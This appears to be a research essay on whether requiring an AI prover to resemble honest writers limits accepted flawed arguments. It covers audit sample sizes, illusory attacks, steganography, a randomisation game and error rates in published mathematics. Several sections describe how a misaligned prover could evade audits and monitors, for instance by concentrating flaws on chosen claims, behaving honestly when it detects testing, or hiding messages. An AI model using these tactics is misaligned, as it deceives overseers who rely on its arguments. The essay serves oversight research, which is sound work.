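Requiring the prover to resemble honest writers therefore seems to contribute nothing, whether or not the observer can recognise flaws. An observer who can hold the prover's flaw rate to the honest level must be able to recognise flaws, and so could have checked the arguments directly. If the observer can't recognise flaws, no restriction they can enforce will limit the flaw rate.

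The best reply is that an observer who is far too slow to be the verifier can still check a sample of arguments and estimate how often the verifier accepts a flawed one. Suppose a fast verifier has to judge 10,000 arguments, and an expert could judge each one correctly in a working day. At 220 working days a year, one expert would need about 45 years to check them all, but three and a half years to check a sample of 770. Developers can then penalise or retrain a prover if its flawed arguments are accepted too often.

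I think this answers half of the charge, because it shows that someone can enforce the useful version of the restriction without checking everything. But such an audit limits the rate of flaws, whether or not the prover's text resembles honest text. The honest distribution is used only to choose the limit. Developers could set the limit at 0.5% without asking what honest writers achieve, and the prover could pass with arguments in a style that no human uses.

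The reply also depends on experts being reliable when they have enough time. This is plausible for a page of algebra, but in Arbital's examples no reasonable amount of time is enough. Sampling doesn't help with arguments that no available auditor can judge.

### What an audit costs

The number 770 comes from a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes the test in its account of detectability. The auditor compares the hypothesis that the prover's rate of accepted flaws is 2% with the hypothesis that it is the honest rate of 1%. After each argument, the auditor calculates the probability of the finding under each hypothesis and adds the log of the ratio of these probabilities to a running total.

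1. A flawed argument is twice as likely under the 2% hypothesis, so it adds log 2, or 0.693 nats.
2. A sound argument is slightly less likely under that hypothesis, so it subtracts log(0.99/0.98), or 0.01015 nats.
3. If the true rate is 2%, the average gain per argument is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015, or 0.00391 nats. This is the KL divergence between the two hypotheses for a single finding.
4. Evidence of 20 to 1 is log 20, or 3.00 nats. Dividing by 0.00391 gives about 770 arguments.

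Among 770 arguments, the auditor would expect about 15 flawed ones from such a prover and about 8 from honest writers. Clearing an honest prover takes more arguments. If the true rate is 1%, the total falls by only 0.00312 nats per argument on average, so it takes about 960 arguments to reach 20 to 1 in the prover's favour.

Larger departures can be detected from far fewer arguments. At the same odds, a prover with a rate of 10% would be detected after about 21. Very rare flaws are much harder to measure, and telling a rate of two in a million from one in a million would take nearly eight million correct judgments. An audit can therefore show that a prover is not grossly worse than honest writers, but it can't confirm a very low rate.

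These figures all assume that auditors never err. If auditors instead miss 30% of the flaws and raise a false alarm on 5% of the sound arguments, they flag 6.3% of the arguments from a 2% prover and 5.65% from a 1% prover, and the evidence per argument falls to 0.00038 nats. The audit then needs about 7,800 arguments, most of the 10,000 it was meant to avoid checking. A larger sample doesn't help if the adversary uses only flaws that the auditors miss. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) makes the same point about a simple model of testing, in which a large enough test set seems to reduce the harm from a misaligned AI to any desired level. The model doesn't apply if the AI can cause harm in ways that bypass detection, or if it can sometimes be sure that nobody is testing it.

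Auditors can avoid that second exception by checking arguments that people have already relied on, chosen at random after the prover sent them. There is then no separate test for the prover to detect, but some errors cause harm before anyone finds them.

Auditing can also deter deliberate flaws. If auditors check 770 of 10,000 arguments, a flaw has about a one in 13 chance of being checked, so a penalty of more than 13 times the prover's gain makes the flaw unprofitable on average. This works only on flaws that the prover knows about. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes a related scheme for tasks such as writing an original essay without plagiarising from a library. It changes the reward so that the AI always prefers some other action to one it knows is forbidden. Neither scheme would prevent honest mistakes, but an adversary's advantage over honest writers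 comes largely from choosing its mistakes.

### Matching overall

So far the audit only counts flaws. Suppose honest writers answer 10,000 questions and make 100 accepted errors, scattered roughly at random. A prover can also make 100 errors but put them all on the 100 claims it cares about. It is then wrong on all of those claims, while its overall flaw rate is still 1%, the same as the honest writers'.

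In principle, comparing complete texts would reveal this, because if each text states its question, a prover that matches honest writing perfectly over whole texts also matches it on each question. But this prover's average distance from honest writing is small. Its total variation distance is 99% on a targeted question and 1% on any other, which averages to about 2%. Its KL divergence is 4.6 nats on a targeted question and 0.01 on any other, which averages to 0.056. A developer who allowed a total variation distance of 5% or a KL divergence of 1 nat, averaged over questions, would accept this prover.

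*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports a harmless case of the same thing. Foster had language models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which each player picks one of two actions and a predictable player loses. The best strategy for one of the players was to pick each action half the time. In one version of the game, a model called Gemma 4 picked the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, the pooled replies split evenly and looked perfectly random, but anyone who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice.

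How much targeting matters depends on whether some questions are more important than others. In *Low Stakes Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a low-stakes situation as one where we care very little about any small number of decisions, and so only about average behaviour over long periods. In such a situation, a hundred errors in 10,000 answers do about the same damage wherever they fall, so it is enough to measure the average error rate with a random audit.

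Christiano's formal version considers T decisions, where ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause and k is the delay before developers can retrain the system on its latest behaviour. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, from growing faster than ρ × k × √T. If retraining achieves this, the loss per decision shrinks as T grows. But the bound is useful only if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. One false claim that a bridge design or a new AI system is safe could make ρ enormous. Christiano also warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes, because things can get worse through many small steps that people don't understand.

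Developers can respond by auditing where the stakes are high. If they know which 100 claims matter, they can check only those. If they know only that the important claims lie in one of twenty subject areas, they might want a guarantee for each area, but checking 770 arguments per area would require 15,400 arguments, and there are only 10,000. And if the adversary's priorities are secret, the auditors may divide the claims into the wrong groups.

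An adversary can also concentrate its flaws in time. Cavalar and colleagues describe a sampler that makes one random choice at the start. With probability 1 − ε it behaves honestly throughout, and with probability ε it sends nothing honest. They prove that any test which always passes honest samples will pass this sampler with probability at least 1 − ε, however many samples it looks at, because the sampler behaves honestly with that probability. A clean audit of one batch is therefore evidence about that batch, and about the next one only if nothing important has changed between them.

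### Matching per question

Requiring a match on each question separately keeps the prover from concentrating its errors on chosen questions. If the honest error rate b is 1% and the total variation limit is 5% on every question, the prover can be wrong at most 6% of the time on any of them, including those it cares about most.

This is hard to test because most questions have few honest answers on record, and a new research question has none. Even with unlimited honest writers, an observer who knew nothing about the prover would need far too many samples. Checking whether samples follow a given distribution over strings of n bits takes roughly √(2^n) samples. For 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly 10^15 samples.

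Cavalar and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that the prover is itself an efficient program. The number of samples then needs to grow only as a fixed power of n, because a short program can't produce long, complicated departures from the target without leaving regularities in its output. Their basic method compares the length of the shortest program that would generate all the samples with the length expected if the samples came from the target distribution. If the samples compress too well, they came from a different distribution. But finding that shortest program is again computationally hard.

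Their result also requires a target distribution given as a program. Nobody has such a program for honest mathematicians, though a trained imitator can stand in for one. Baek, Africa and colleagues meet the same obstacle in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material. Classical detection methods require knowing what the material would look like without hidden messages, which the researchers consider infeasible for the reasoning of language models. They instead compare how much usable information a text gives to agents who can decode it and agents who can't.

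Auditing each question separately would be simpler than fully comparing texts, because the auditors would count only flaws. But they would still have to judge hundreds of independent replies to each question, and by then they would almost certainly know the answer.

### Matching per conclusion

A third comparison uses only honest arguments for the same conclusion as the prover's. Readers naturally make this comparison when they ask whether a proof reads like a normal proof of its claim. If the claim is false, every honest argument for it is flawed, so the prover can match those arguments perfectly without ever sending a sound one.

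Suppose 98% of honest replies to a question reach the right answer, 2% reach a particular wrong one, and the verifier accepts half of the wrong ones. Then b is 1%. A prover that always argues for the wrong answer, using arguments in the same proportions as the honest replies that reach it, misleads the verifier 50% of the time. If it also drops the arguments the verifier would reject, it misleads the verifier every time, with a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, by this comparison.

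A test can inadvertently compare the prover only with honest writers who reached the same conclusion. If a text states a wrong answer in its first line, a language model counts the surprise of that answer once (about 3.9 nats if honest writers give it 2% of the time) and then scores the rest as a continuation of a text with that answer. Assigning the prover a side to argue restricts the comparison in the same way from the start. The comparison can constrain the flaw rate only if it includes how often honest writers reach the prover's conclusion.

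### Illusory attacks as a precedent

Franzmeyer and colleagues studied an adversary of this kind in a setting where everything could be measured. The victim is a program trained to control some system using sensor readings. The adversary alters the readings to make the victim perform badly, but tries to avoid anything that would look statistically unusual to the victim, because a victim that detects an attack may shut down or call for help.

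The smallest example has one step. The system starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the victim sees the state and picks one of two actions. Without an adversary, the victim earns an average reward of 1. An adversary that always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0. But the victim then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and would notice this after enough rounds.

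The subtler adversary always lies when the state is 1 and lies half the time when it is 2. The victim sees a report of state 1 only when the truth is 2 and the adversary lies, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The reports therefore have exactly their normal frequencies, so no test on them, efficient or not, can detect the adversary. The victim's reward falls to 1/6, and the victim keeps this small amount because the adversary has to stay undetectable.

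Here the reports the victim sees have exactly the right overall distribution, but their relation to the truth has changed. A test on the reports alone can't detect this, just as counting flaws can't reveal which claims they support. Someone who checked the true state in even a few rounds would catch the adversary almost at once, and audits are useful for the same reason.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tried four standard simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They gave the victim a detector set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. The learned attack in the table used reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from normal observations. The perfect attack mirrored the starting position and fed the victim a consistent simulation of what would have followed from it. The percentages show how often the detector raised an alarm, and higher rewards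 are better for the victim.

| Task | Normal reward | Standard attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Remaining undetectable barely weakened the adversary's attack on CartPole but weakened it greatly on Hopper, where the perfect attack removed less than a third of the reward. The researchers also showed ten students short videos of two of the tasks. The students marked 34% of the normal videos as suspicious, 32% of those with an illusory attack, and more than 80% of those with a standard attack. Ten students are too few to show that the first two rates are equal, but the contrast with standard attacks is clear.

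The analogy with arguments is limited because the victim never sees the true state, whereas a flawed argument contains its flaw, and a reader with enough skill and time can find it. So the precedent shows that harmful behaviour can pass any test of normal appearance, but not that a flaw in a written proof is equally well hidden.

### Making the prover randomise

Developers might try to stop a prover from exploiting its free choices by taking those choices away. *Unexploitable search* (2025), from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes training an AI to randomise among equally good outputs. The paper addresses a broader problem than flawed proofs. A request for code or research advice has many acceptable answers, and a misaligned AI could always give good answers but pick ones that also serve another purpose, such as making a later attack easier or carrying a hidden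 message.

Matching the honest distribution of outputs wouldn't stop a prover from hiding a message in its outputs. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* describes a method for hiding information in innocent content so that the result is statistically identical to content with nothing hidden in it. To prevent this, the prover's randomness has to be real, not a secret message that looks random.

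One way to get randomness is to reward the AI for entropy, a measure of how spread out its outputs are, but the team sees two obstacles. The ideal solution, which samples each output in proportion to its reward, is probably intractable, and an AI that falls short of it can raise its entropy in useless ways, such as varying the names of variables in a program. Another method, from theoretical computer science, picks a random hash function that turns each output into k bits, and accepts only outputs whose bits are all zero. This fails too, because each extra bit halves the number of acceptable outputs, and k might have to be in the thousands, so no efficient algorithm could find an acceptable output.

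So the team proposes a game between two players, Alice and Bob.

1. Bob sees the task and secretly picks a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who hasn't seen the rule, produces an output.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins provided he can produce an output with a similar score that his rule doesn't label evil. Otherwise Alice wins.

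Suppose a task has ten top-scoring outputs and Alice always gives the third. Bob learns to label that one evil, offers another, and wins every time. If Alice picks among the ten at random, Bob does best to label nine of them evil and offer the tenth, and she still wins one time in ten. With unlimited computing power, the equilibrium is for Alice to choose uniformly among all high-scoring outputs and for Bob to label all but a random one of them as evil.

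To get from there to safety, the team assumes "symmetric solutions", meaning that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible score. This holds, for instance, if bad outputs are good ones with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without lowering the score much. The team concludes that at least half of Alice's outputs are good, which it calls a weak goal and a starting point.

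Even this seems too optimistic for subtle errors in proofs. The conclusion holds only if each bad output has its own good partner, but the assumption as stated lets many bad outputs share one. If a correct proof has 50 steps and the verifier would miss one particular mistake in each, there are 50 flawed versions for every sound one. If Alice chose uniformly among these, she would send a sound proof only about 2% of the time. The team says that "near" still needs a formal definition. A suitable one might require separate partners, but ordinary proofs would then often violate the assumption. Honest writers do far better than a uniform choice because they are trying to be right.

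A commenter named Ryan raised a different objection. If Bob has a rule that detects evil outputs, he presumably also has the opposite rule, which labels harmless outputs evil. He would use the opposite rule against an Alice who always behaves well, which would push her to behave badly about half the time. Ryan saw no way to turn an incentive to be evil half the time into an incentive to be evil almost never, and concluded that the proposal fails.

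The team replied that the symmetric solutions assumption had obscured its intuition. The team expects nearly all of the outputs in the ideal distribution to be good, so an Alice who is always nice would already be close to equilibrium. Ryan answered that this relied on the same ideal the game was supposed to do without. The team also argued that most of Bob's possible rules have nothing to do with safety. Against a harmless Alice, Bob would mostly use rules about structure, such as which paper a research proposal draws on. If Alice were scheming, his rules would force her to spread her outputs over many side goals, so she couldn't pursue the same one across many tasks.

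The team then separated three levels of ambition: covering nearly all reasonable outputs, preventing side goals from lining up across tasks, and keeping the total probability of harm low. It considered the first two fairly achievable but doubted that the third was achievable for problems like backdoors in code, and said this was essentially Ryan's point. I think this doubt is decisive for flawed proofs. Randomising could usefully stop a prover from saving its 100 errors for the 100 claims it cares about, but it gives no reason to expect that the prover will make only 100 errors.

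Current language models also don't do it well unprompted. In the rest of Foster's experiments, six models had to choose between two actions with stated probabilities, such as 1/3 and 2/3. None did so reliably without a tool for drawing random numbers. The tool helped a great deal with that task, but most of the models remained exploitable in the game itself, where they also had to work out the right probabilities. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that training models to be helpful and safe also tends to make them easier for a simple fixed opponent to beat in games that require randomness. Neither result rules out the proposal, since Alice would train on her game directly. The team suggests training a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then having it play the game to see whether the vulnerability rate returns to normal.

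Ryan preferred to penalise the AI for departing from what a human would do. Under this proposal, people would pick up the AI's output at any point partway through and continue it as effectively and safely as possible. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and the AI would be penalised for its KL divergence from that model. The penalty discourages anything a person would find very odd, and it doesn't treat all high-scoring outputs as equally desirable. The team agreed that such a penalty would be worth adding, but worried that the method holds the AI to roughly human ability and needs a continuing supply of human work. It didn't want to assume either condition for AI systems that do advanced research.

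For subtle errors, the human reference is clearly better than a uniform one, since it starts from a flaw rate of perhaps 1% instead of 50% or more. It also compares texts question by question. But a training penalty is usually an average over questions, so a prover can concentrate its departures from the reference on the questions where it gains most from them. Suppose a prover weighs its own gain from each deception against such a penalty, with each nat of divergence subtracting one unit. The formula for a penalised reward then implies that a gain of one unit raises its rate of accepted flaws on a question from 1% to about 2.7%, and a gain of ten units raises it to 99.6%.

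## The record of undetected errors in honest writing

The examples so far have assumed that one honest reply in a hundred contains a flaw that the verifier misses. Kempe's proof is a single case, so it can't show whether that rate is realistic. Published papers are a better source for an estimate, because any errors in them got past referees. Nobody seems to have checked a large random sample of published proofs line by line. The existing estimates come from one unusually careful reviewer, authors who withdrew their own papers, and audits by language models. Each of these sources counts different things as errors.

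### One careful reader

*Mathematical Reviews* publishes reviews of papers that have already appeared in journals. Few of its reviewers read the papers closely, but George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, did, and he often reported mistakes. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022) went through all 84 of Bergman's reviews and found that 28, a third, reported an error. He counted an error only if a statement in a proof or result was wrong, the author had believed it, and Lamport thought the mistake serious. He excluded typos and easily corrected slips.

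A result itself was wrong in 11 of the 28 papers, which is 13% of all the papers Bergman reviewed. Another 20% contained a faulty proof of a result that may well be true. For about ten years, Lamport told audiences that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) corrects this to "incorrect proofs or theorems". The relevant figure for a prover defending a false claim is 13%.

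The sample is small and far from random. All the papers were in Bergman's area of expertise, mainly ring theory, and two of the papers without errors only corrected errors that Bergman had reported earlier. Whether a mistake is an error or a typo depends on what the author believed, which Lamport had to guess from the reviews. A second count of the first 51 reviews, about 25 years after the original one, again gave 17 errors, but Lamport settled one borderline case in the way that made the totals agree. Even if the sample had been random, 11 wrong results in 84 would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 22%.

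### Authors who withdrew their own papers

arXiv is a website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected every withdrawal on the site up to September 2024, along with the comments explaining them, and had GPT-4 sort the comments by reason. The largest group, 6,018 withdrawals or about 40%, gave a critical error as the reason, such as a mistake of fact or method. The judges here are mostly the authors themselves. The researchers labelled 1,620 comments by hand and found that GPT-4 had identified this group almost perfectly, but this only shows that the model understood the comments. Some of the 6,018 are repeat versions of the same paper. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which turns part of the collection into a benchmark, leaves out some comments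 that blame a sign error in equation 1 in identical words, apparently copied from an old template.

The site held about 2.6 million papers in late 2024, so these withdrawals come to about 0.2% of them, less than a hundredth of the error rate among the papers Bergman read. Most of the gap probably arises because an error is counted only if somebody finds it and the author accepts it and withdraws the paper, instead of posting a corrected version or doing nothing. Withdrawals for any reason are much more common in differential geometry (8.0%) and combinatorics (4.7%) than in machine learning (1.3%). A fatal gap in the main proof may leave a mathematician with nothing to publish, whereas a machine-learning paper can often survive an error in one of its experiments, so the higher rates needn't mean that mathematicians are less careful.

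According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions, told *Nature* that peer review generally catches errors of this kind before publication. Bergman's reviews are evidence against this in mathematics, since journals had already published the papers.

### Language models as auditors

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 2,500 machine-learning papers from the leading conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes in each paper, and a second removed those it judged to be false alarms. The checker reported 4.7 mistakes per paper and found at least one in 99% of papers. It classed 54% of the mistakes as mathematical, but this category includes typos in equations as well as invalid proofs.

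The checker also marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they might change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. About 27% of the papers had at least one such mistake. This category is still broad. In one case, a paper described a data set as a hundred times larger than it was.

To test the checker, the researchers examined all 316 of its findings in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They did this themselves and could see the checker's explanations. They chose the 60 papers only from those with a potentially substantive mistake, so the 83.2% may not hold for other papers. False alarms often came from misread symbols, such as a lost square root. The researchers rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive and the checker rated 76, but they agreed on only 62. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker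 found 60% of them, so it probably missed mistakes in real papers too.

*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports a larger automated survey of mathematics papers on arXiv, with error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview. The paper reports no human check of a sample, so nobody can tell how many of these errors are real. False alarms on one sound paper in ten would alone produce rates of about this size. The number of papers surveyed also varies, from over 37,000 in the abstract to over 65,000 in the conclusion, while the table of results adds up to 48,996. The error rate for category theory is 6.1% in some places and 0% in others.

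The individual verdicts are also hard to interpret. Rivin lists seven papers by Leonhard Euler as containing errors, but the verdict on four of them is that the model's own attempt was also wrong, and the verdict on another is that Euler's paper was "incomplete". The survey shows that a language model can produce plausible objections to a great many papers, but its percentages can't be used as error rates.

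### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote the statements of the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, one of the top mathematics journals, in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Anyone who writes a theorem in Lean has to state every condition it needs. The researchers reviewed their own work and then had AI models compare each formal statement with the paper. The models found seven papers in which the theorem was false because the paper had left out an assumption.

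One of these theorems bounds a quantity that is always positive by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ is 1 because the logarithm is then zero. Another, about polynomials with random whole-number coefficients, fails when n is 2. A third needs a certain set to be non-empty. Browning and colleagues call almost all of these slips trivial, and they seem unlikely to mislead a specialist.

Seven in 50 is 14%, but the sample is only a quarter of the 207 papers the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026, and 36 of the 50 were among the 40 whose theorems were easiest to state. The audit also covered only the theorem statements, not the proofs.

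### How the arguments fail

Like the slips in the *Annals*, some mistakes in longer and harder work are missing hypotheses. MIP\* = RE is a result about what a verifier can learn by questioning several provers who share quantum entanglement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents formalized in Lean a hundred-page proof of one of the main theorems behind that result. The agents repaired two side conditions in the published theorem and several mistakes in tracking error terms. The theorem still holds, with a slightly better bound.

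Authors also rely on published results that are false or weaker than they need. Of the first 51 papers that Bergman reviewed, eight had wrong results, two of them because they used results from two of the others. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein lists such cases in *Proof errors*, including a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961 and that many people used until Amnon Neeman gave a counterexample in 2002. More recently, Daniel Litt described an attempt to prove a conjecture that ran into one wrong paper after another. Mathematicians can't avoid this risk entirely, because they can't personally check every result their work depends on. They rely instead on people they know and journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains.

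Sometimes a step has no proof at all. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case of "quasithin" groups remained a gap for more than two decades after the full result was announced. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a two-volume proof.

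A single missing symbol can also invalidate a proof. In 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir was helping to put mathematics into machine-readable form when he noticed that Norbert Roby had failed to copy a symbol from one line of a proof to the next. The Czech report *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se dala opravit*, from Lidovky.cz, describes how this error invalidated the proof of a result on which part of modern geometry depended. The proof had stood for 59 years according to the report, or 48 by Bernstein's dates. The result turned out to have another proof.

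On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results by an unreleased model on 372 families of problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit.

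Three in 722 is a poor guide to honest writing in general, because a model wrote these manuscripts and many people were looking for mistakes in them. The manuscripts also illustrate a drawback of requiring text to look human. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, told reporters that some of them were "AI slop" and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A filter for honest-looking mathematics might well have rejected them too, whether or not the results were right.

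Kempe's error was in the case analysis. An argument can also leave out a case. The classification of finite simple groups omitted one, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in. Omissions like this are hard to see because every case on the page can be correct, and the reader has to notice that another is missing.

### False theorems and repairable proofs

A flawed proof of a true theorem, such as Kempe's, helps a dishonest prover only if the question is about the faulty step itself. Most of the mistakes above are therefore of limited use to such a prover. The theorem behind MIP\* = RE needed small repairs, another proof replaced Roby's, and Aschbacher and Smith filled the gap in the classification.

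Bianchi and colleagues give an example of each kind. In a 2024 paper on contrastive learning, a proof used G(a + b) = G(a) + G(b) where the triangle inequality gives only ≤, and left out an absolute value sign. Correcting the two lines repairs the proof. A 2021 paper on neural networks that process graphs has a worse problem. Its theorem is that the network always gives different graphs different outputs if each of its components always gives different inputs different outputs. But the network pools the numbers attached to the nodes before and after processing without recording which number came from where.

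A counterexample needs only two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes:

1. The nodes of one graph start with the numbers 0 and 2, and those of the other with 1 and 3.
2. The network turns 0 into 1, 1 into 0, 2 into 3, and 3 into 2, so it never gives two inputs the same output.
3. The first graph's pool contains 0 and 2 from before and 1 and 3 from after. The second graph's contains 1 and 3 from before and 0 and 2 from after.
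4. Both pools are {0, 1, 2, 3}, so the network gives both graphs the same output.

A prover could have cited this paper to defend a false claim about what such networks can distinguish, and reviewers at a leading conference had accepted the proof.

False theorems can survive for years and have practical consequences. In 2004, Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that became an international standard. Bernstein records that in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and demonstrated practical attacks. For fourteen years, a prover asked whether OCB2 was secure could have answered "yes" and sent a published proof by a well-known cryptographer. This is the strongest recorded example supporting the objection, because the answer was wrong, the argument was honest, and people relied on it.

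In a similar example from physics, a much-cited 2006 paper on a model with two pairs of Higgs bosons gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee stability. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to write the argument in Lean and found a case that meets the condition but isn't stable, according to *Наукові дослідження з фізики містять помилки*, a Ukrainian report from Фокус. The physicists who wrote the 2006 paper agreed. Tooby-Smith doesn't expect the mistake to undermine later work.

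In other cases, nobody knows whether the theorem is true, as Semyon Alesker wrote of one he retracted from the *Annals* in 2007, eight years after its publication. A prover trying to defend a wrong answer could use such a proof, but the answer might happen to be right.

The largest recent set of errors comes from Axiom Math, a start-up that uses AI to write machine-checked proofs. According to Bernstein, in October 2026 it published counterexamples to more than 30 claims in the literature on the classification of finite simple groups. A counterexample shows that a claim is false as stated, but not whether an extra hypothesis would make it true or whether anything important depends on it. Specialists already expected some errors in this literature. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) thank about twenty people for reporting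 mistakes in their own volumes.

### What machine-checked proof removes and what remains

Lean checks every step of a proof, which rules out unproved steps, sign errors and missing cases. It also rules out missing hypotheses, because nobody can prove a false statement. It rules out misused citations too, as long as someone has also written the cited result in Lean. By October 2, 2026, contributors had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems, in their corrected forms.

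The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. Besides the seven papers with missing assumptions, the AI audit of the *Annals* theorems found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, which mathematicians experienced in Lean had written by hand and reviewed in depth. A larger public collection, FormalConjectures, held 3,604 formal statements by the same date and had needed 511 corrections of this kind. An adversary could exploit this limitation by giving a valid proof of a statement slightly different from the one the reader wants. A statement that omits a condition or defines a term oddly can look normal.

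Errors can also go undetected when a formal proof assumes published results. The project behind *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), on a problem in geometry, at first assumed results from 48 sources. An AI agent trying to extend the work found problems with two of them. One was a false statement in the literature, correctly translated into Lean, and the other was a mismatch between a source and its translation. If an assumed result is false, the main theorem may hold only because nothing can satisfy its assumptions, and Lean would still accept the proof. The researchers responded by proving the assumed results in Lean, one source at a time.

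Formalizing standard references reduces this second problem. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom announced a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, in November 2026. Authors who cite a result from it can now refer to a checked version.

The checking program can also contain bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports a bug it found in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company used it to make Lean accept a fake proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Anthropic's real formal proof takes 13 million lines. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

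These remaining weaknesses are in the statement, the definitions, the list of assumptions and the program. Readers therefore know where to look for errors, which is a big improvement over a thousand pages of prose in which any line might be wrong. But most honest writing has no formal version. Even OpenAI, which has a model that can write Lean, provided formal proofs for only about 42% of the main results in its October release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of those results to be right or fixable, but he worries about the more than half that have no formal proof.

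### Why none of these figures is the accepted-flaw rate

| Source | Papers | What counted | Who judged | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport | 84 in one reviewer's field | serious error in a proof or result | Bergman, then Lamport | 33% (wrong result: 13%) |
| Rao and colleagues | all of arXiv to September 2024 | withdrawal for a critical error | mostly the authors | about 0.2% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 at random, machine learning | potentially substantive mistake | GPT-5 | 27% |
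| Rivin | about 49,000 in five fields | error found by the system | language models | 4–14% |
| Browning and colleagues | 50, mostly easy to state | theorem false as stated | AI models, then the researchers | 14% |

The accepted-flaw rate b applies to single replies to one question, but all five rows count papers, which usually contain many arguments. If a paper has 20 lemmas and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious error, about a third of such papers will contain at least one. Bergman's 33% is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 2% per lemma.

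For published papers, the figures also describe only the arguments that referees accepted, while b covers everything honest writers submit. If a journal accepts 40% of submissions and a third of the accepted papers are flawed, about 13% of submissions are both flawed and accepted. The rate depends on the verifier too. A verifier as careful as Bergman would have rejected all 28 papers in which Bergman found errors.

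Error rates differ most between questions, and an average doesn't show this. Before 2002, an algebraist asked whether Roos's theorem was true would probably have said yes and cited the 1961 paper, and most colleagues would have accepted this. On that question, b was close to 1, and an adversary could hardly have misled readers more often than an honest writer. For a routine exercise with a well-known answer, b may be practically zero. If a survey found an average of 1%, that could mean either that every question has a rate of 1% or that a few questions have a rate near 100%.

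The figures show that b is above zero for some questions and expert readers, which is enough for the objection if the restriction only checks support. They don't justify a specific number such as 1%. The rate could be much lower for a verifier that sees only short, routine arguments, and much higher for one that has little time to check research-level proofs.

Resemblance to familiar work may itself raise the rate of undetected errors. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist who later found errors in his own published proofs, observed that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments they know to be correct. Bernstein quotes this remark in the list. If human readers behave this way, then forcing a prover to write familiar-looking proofs puts its errors where readers are least likely to look for them.

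An adversary also has to find the flaws, and this has become cheap. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, and about one paper in four has a potentially substantive mistake, so finding such a paper costs less than $2 on average. Most of these papers would be useless to the adversary, because the mistake is repairable or unrelated to the claim it is defending. A verifier can also run the same checker and reject whatever it flags, so the adversary needs flaws that its own tools find and the verifier's tools miss.

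## Tests of human and AI checkers on flawed arguments

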